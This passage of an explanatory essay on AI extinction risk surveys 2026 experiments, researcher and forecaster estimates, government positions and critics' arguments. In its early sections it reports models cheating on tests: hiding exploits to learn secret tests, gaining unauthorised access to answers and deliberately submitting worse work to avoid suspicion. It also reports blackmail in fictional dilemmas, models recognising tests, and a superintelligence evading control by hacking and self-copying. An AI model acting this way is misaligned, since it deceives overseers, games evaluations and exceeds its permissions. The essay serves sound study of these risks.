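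Seeking reward and cheating are different things. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026), a post by one of the researchers on the o3 study, gives the example of a program that steered a racing boat in circles because this earned a high score. The program cheated, but it had no concept of a grader. A model can also seek reward without cheating, for example by leaving a software test alone because it predicts that a grader would notice tampering.

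Language models trained to cheat seem to be influenced more by what they believe a grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues examined a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat. Its beliefs about the grader's taste changed how often it used one coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the change rose from 2 points to 15.

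Some recent cheating has been elaborate. Højmark and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests by METR, hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

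A model might cheat because its goal is a high score, because cheating worked in training, or because it cannot finish the task honestly, so cheating alone does not establish its motive.

### Whether training can instil better goals

If a machine had firmly fixed goals, its developers would struggle to change them. Anthropic's work after the blackmail tests suggests that developers can change at least some of the behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training older Claude models to behave better in fictional dilemmas.

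Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* summarises a comparison of training examples with and without reasons. Before this training, a model resorted to blackmail in 22% of cases. The rate fell to 15% after training on examples of good responses, and to 3% when the same responses included ethical reasoning.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on conversations in which an AI advises a user who faces a dilemma. These conversations differ greatly from the blackmail scene because the AI itself faces no threat. Yet about 3 million tokens of them (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as some 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test. Training on those examples improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

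Stories helped reduce the blackmail, which fits the suspicion that it came partly from stories about AIs that behave badly. The blackmail also does not seem to have come from a deep goal that was hard to change, since a modest amount of advice about other people's problems largely removed it.

According to Anthropic's post, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail on this test. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, and OpenAI says this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Good behaviour in a test is therefore only limited evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues also worry that training against bad behaviour might only teach a reward-seeking model what graders reward in that setting, without changing its underlying preferences. The improvement on separate audits is some evidence against this, but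 audits are graded too, so a reward-seeking model might behave well in them for the same reason.

Lindsey is less encouraging about training in general, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because the most obvious method, training on cases like the test, failed to generalize. Some other methods worked better, in tests on older models and certain kinds of dilemma.

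OpenAI rewarded models directly for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and reported broad improvements. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. The method is useful, but its results depend so much on the model and the data that developers cannot yet rely on it to give a new, more powerful system the goals they intend.

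### The kinds of self-direction in these results

Agents clearly direct themselves in the weakest sense, in that they work without step-by-step instructions. Szeider's agents went a little further by also inventing their own tasks, although they did so in response to an invitation in their instructions.

The blackmail and cheating results support the stronger sense of self-direction, in which a machine chooses its own instrumental goals. Without being told to, models threatened an executive or uncovered secret tests because doing so served another goal, such as the one in their instructions or a high score. They did not do this reliably, and further training changed the rate of blackmail so much that it is better to regard blackmail as a tendency that training can strengthen or weaken than as a general property of intelligent machines.

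Of the behaviors in these experiments, reward-seeking comes closest to self-direction in the strongest sense, in which a machine has final goals that go against its makers' wishes. OpenAI did not intend to produce a model that would break promises to please a grader. But the o3 study cannot establish whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. None of these experiments found a model that kept a goal while its makers tried to train it away. The nearest result is that the larger models, answering "A" or "B", stated a dislike of having their preferences reversed.

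## How researchers, forecasters and governments judge the scenario

Experiments can test parts of the scenario but not humanity's displacement itself, so researchers have also asked AI developers and skilled forecasters how likely that is. Their answers range from less than 0.5% to 70%, partly because they answered different questions.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The respondents expected superintelligence less than thirty years after machines reached roughly human-level intelligence, and put the chance that this would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three, though "bad" includes many outcomes short of extinction.

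The most frequently quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues. They invited researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, about 15% of those invited. One question, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces, was what probability participants put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A few high answers can raise the mean this far above the median. For example, answers of 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60% would have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

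That question covers more than the Frankenstein scenario, because a plague that terrorists designed with AI would count too. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. The respondents had probably not worked out exact numbers, and their answers are best read as a sign that many AI researchers take the danger seriously. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites another result from the survey that supports this reading, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

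Grace has led the survey four times and answers doubts about its method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. More than 1,000 researchers took part in the latest round, in December 2024. Their median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). OpenAI released its AI agents' solution to one such problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, so publishing AI research evidently doesn't make someone good at predicting where AI will go.

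The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same extinction question, and the median answer before the event was about 50%. People who choose to attend an event about extinction are probably more worried than most. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed Grace's question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Because the models learned from human writing, their answers are better evidence of what people have written about the risk than of the risk itself.

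### Why experts and superforecasters differ

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) brought 89 of them together with 80 experts in a tournament to forecast threats to humanity. It lasted four months and included several stages in which participants discussed their forecasts and tried to persuade one another (Hadshar, 2023). The AI experts' final median forecast was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

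One explanation for the disagreement is that superforecasters and AI experts start from different evidence. A superforecaster usually begins with how often similar things have happened. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, and people live in so many places that killing all of them would be very hard. An AI expert is more likely to begin with how the technology works and conclude that past inventions are poor guides because none of them could make plans. Selection also contributes to the disagreement, since people who already fear AI are more likely to become experts on its risks.

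In 2023 the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics work through their disagreement for eight weeks to find its source. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 stayed near 20%, and the sceptics' stayed near 0.1%. But over the next thousand years the sceptics gave about a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, a category broader than extinction, and the worried group gave about 40%. The sceptics thought that the world changes slowly and that people would have time to respond, but they did not think the scenario absurd.

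### When powerful AI might arrive

When powerful AI will arrive and what it will do are separate questions. The chance of catastrophe by some date is roughly the chance that powerful AI exists by then multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. Someone who puts the first at 80% and the second at 5% arrives at 4%. Someone who is certain that such AI will exist by 2030, but puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5%, expects faster progress and much less danger.

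For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May 2026 about the arrival of a commercial AI system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they did, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of the 80%.

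Superforecasters on this panel expected such AI slightly sooner than the experts did. So if they still consider extinction much less likely, the reason can't be that they expect slower progress. They must disagree with the experts about what happens once such AI exists. Most of both groups (57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters) expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42% of the public. Expecting a positive effect is consistent with seeing a 5% chance of disaster.

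Anthropic's staff expect much faster AI progress than the American public does. In August 2026 the company put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half the staff and 5% of American workers thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and to a similar degree. The groups therefore seem to disagree about how fast AI will improve rather than about its effects. The questions were about abilities and jobs, so the results don't show how many of the staff expect human extinction.

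### How recent forecasts fared

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts, including his own, and found that nearly everyone had expected too little.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
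| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to eighteen months. Even *AI 2027*, the scenario of a race between companies and states, was fairly close. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65%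 as fast as in their scenario. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses the scenario on the grounds that powerful AI is a long way off. It is a much weaker guide to whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because winning medals in mathematics does not show whether a machine has goals its makers cannot change, or whether people could stop it. Todd also notes that most forecasters, though wrong about AI's abilities, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. This suggests that surprising abilities need not bring equally surprising consequences.

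The Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions in its 2022 tournament and their estimates of existential risk. Short-term accuracy therefore doesn't show whose estimates of extinction to trust. Forecasters usually improve by learning from their misses, which nobody can do with human extinction. Faster AI progress affects estimates of the risk in one way, by leaving less time to find reliable methods of control.

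### Public warnings and government positions

In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists, company leaders and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not say how likely extinction was or what anyone should do about it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a more specific statement, whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

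In 2026, more of the warnings came from inside AI companies. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the alarm that followed. Several researchers then gave estimates of the risk, which *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there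 was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

These figures measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. Williams's figure is conditional, which makes it a warning about a policy as well as a forecast. For comparison, Joe Carlsmith's estimate was more than 10% by 2070. The people who speak up after a colleague resigns are not a random sample of AI researchers. But Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

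Ordinary Americans are worried too. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov poll in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would escape human control. They may worry more about job loss than extinction. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, when Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

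Governments have not gone as far. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on this during its 2027 G20 presidency.

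Both rival powers now have officials or official journals that describe the danger, yet each has a reason to keep developing AI as long as the other does. Maxwell Cade predicted much the same in 1966. Burnham's principle is easier to endorse than to apply, since a government could hand most of its decisions to machines and still insist that a human had signed each one.

### Whether the scenario distracts from present harms

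Many critics object less to the scenario itself than to the attention it receives. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, among others, have argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI does now, such as misinformation, biased decisions and loss of privacy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument as follows:

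1. Talk of existential risk brings AI more hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI does today.
3. So it distracts people from the harms AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew about eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Politicians continued to address present problems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Interest in AI ethics, measured by internet searches and funding for organisations in the field, held steady or grew. Swoboda and colleagues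 grant that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent a takeover.

This is good evidence that attention to present harms did not fall, but weaker evidence that there was no distraction, because that attention might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Like Falk's complaint about stupid machines, the distraction objection could also be right even if the scenario were true. By 2026, present harms were harder to separate from the harms the scenario describes. Hendrix notes that AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' computer systems, which is both a present harm and a small failure of control.

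A related complaint is that AI companies benefit from promoting the scenario. Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may please investors, and strict rules can be easier for large companies to follow than for small ones. Swoboda and colleagues answer that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down their risks. They also cite whistleblowers' complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling regulators about safety problems, which a company that profited from fear would have little reason to do. Many signatories of the 2023 statement had no stake in an AI company.

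Self-interest could push companies' claims in either direction, so it doesn't show whether those claims are right. It is a reason to give little weight to a chief executive's unsupported estimate and more to claims that outsiders can check. Outsiders could check claims about the pace of AI progress, and Todd found that the leaders accused of hype were closer to the truth on this than most of the critics who had accused them.

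### Whether people can stop in time

Some critics argue that AI is dangerous only because people are reckless, greedy or badly informed, and that reducing these failings would deal with the risk without any study of superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, because researchers who each act sensibly could still produce something dangerous when others combine their results. They add that if critics count that as a human failing too, then every technological disaster is one, and advice to reduce human failings doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

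Other critics point to the many points at which people could intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues think intervention is most promising before such a system is built, though people would have to recognise the danger and agree to stop, and no leading company joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023. They see little hope in later interventions, because a superintelligence could get past any obstacle by hacking, persuading people and copying itself. This assumes too much, because critics dispute whether superior intelligence is enough to overcome physical dependence on human industry, and defining superintelligence as excellent at planning doesn't answer them.

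### Agar's expectation of a solution

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), the philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, but argues that people may rationally expect to find out. He thinks the problem resembles extending the range of electric cars. In 2015 the best electric car went 435 kilometres on one charge, and nobody knew exactly how to reach 600, but engineers knew where to look and had been making steady progress. Agar contrasts this with travelling back in time to fetch a live *Tyrannosaurus*, a problem on which nobody has any such lead.

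Agar's main reason is that machines will become capable agents gradually. Early ones will know a great deal but be unable to carry out complicated plans. If a cleaning robot starts ramming people, its makers will notice and fix it. If a program for studying cancer decides to cause the disease, people will notice when it recommends sunbeds and tobacco. People can therefore correct machines' goals as parents correct children, with the added advantage that programmers can rewrite the code. Many such machines would also keep one another in check. Agar accuses Bostrom of confusing the claim that people could not stop a superintelligence that wanted them dead with the claim that AI research is likely to produce one. Bostrom's stories about machines outwitting their guards support only the first.

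That distinction is correct and useful, and part of the forecast has come true. Language models showed bad behaviour while they were still fairly weak, and Anthropic trained its models until the blackmail no longer appeared in its tests. Agar was also right about batteries, since by 2021 one electric car had a range of more than 800 kilometres. But engineers can measure a car's range, and nobody can yet measure whether a model has the right goals or has only learned what its testers reward. Nor can developers correct a trained network by rewriting a faulty line of code. The period when models misbehave clumsily is useful only if developers find general methods for correcting them before it ends, and models that can recognise a likely test are already less clumsy than Agar's cancer program.

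Agar admits that some risk would remain and compares it to jogging, which slightly raises a person's chance of a heart attack that morning but is worth it for the benefits. The comparison works if the risk is tiny, but few people would jog if it carried the 5% risk that the median AI researcher gave in 2023. Joggers also choose to risk only their own lives, while the risk from superintelligence would fall on billions of people who have no say in whether anyone builds it.
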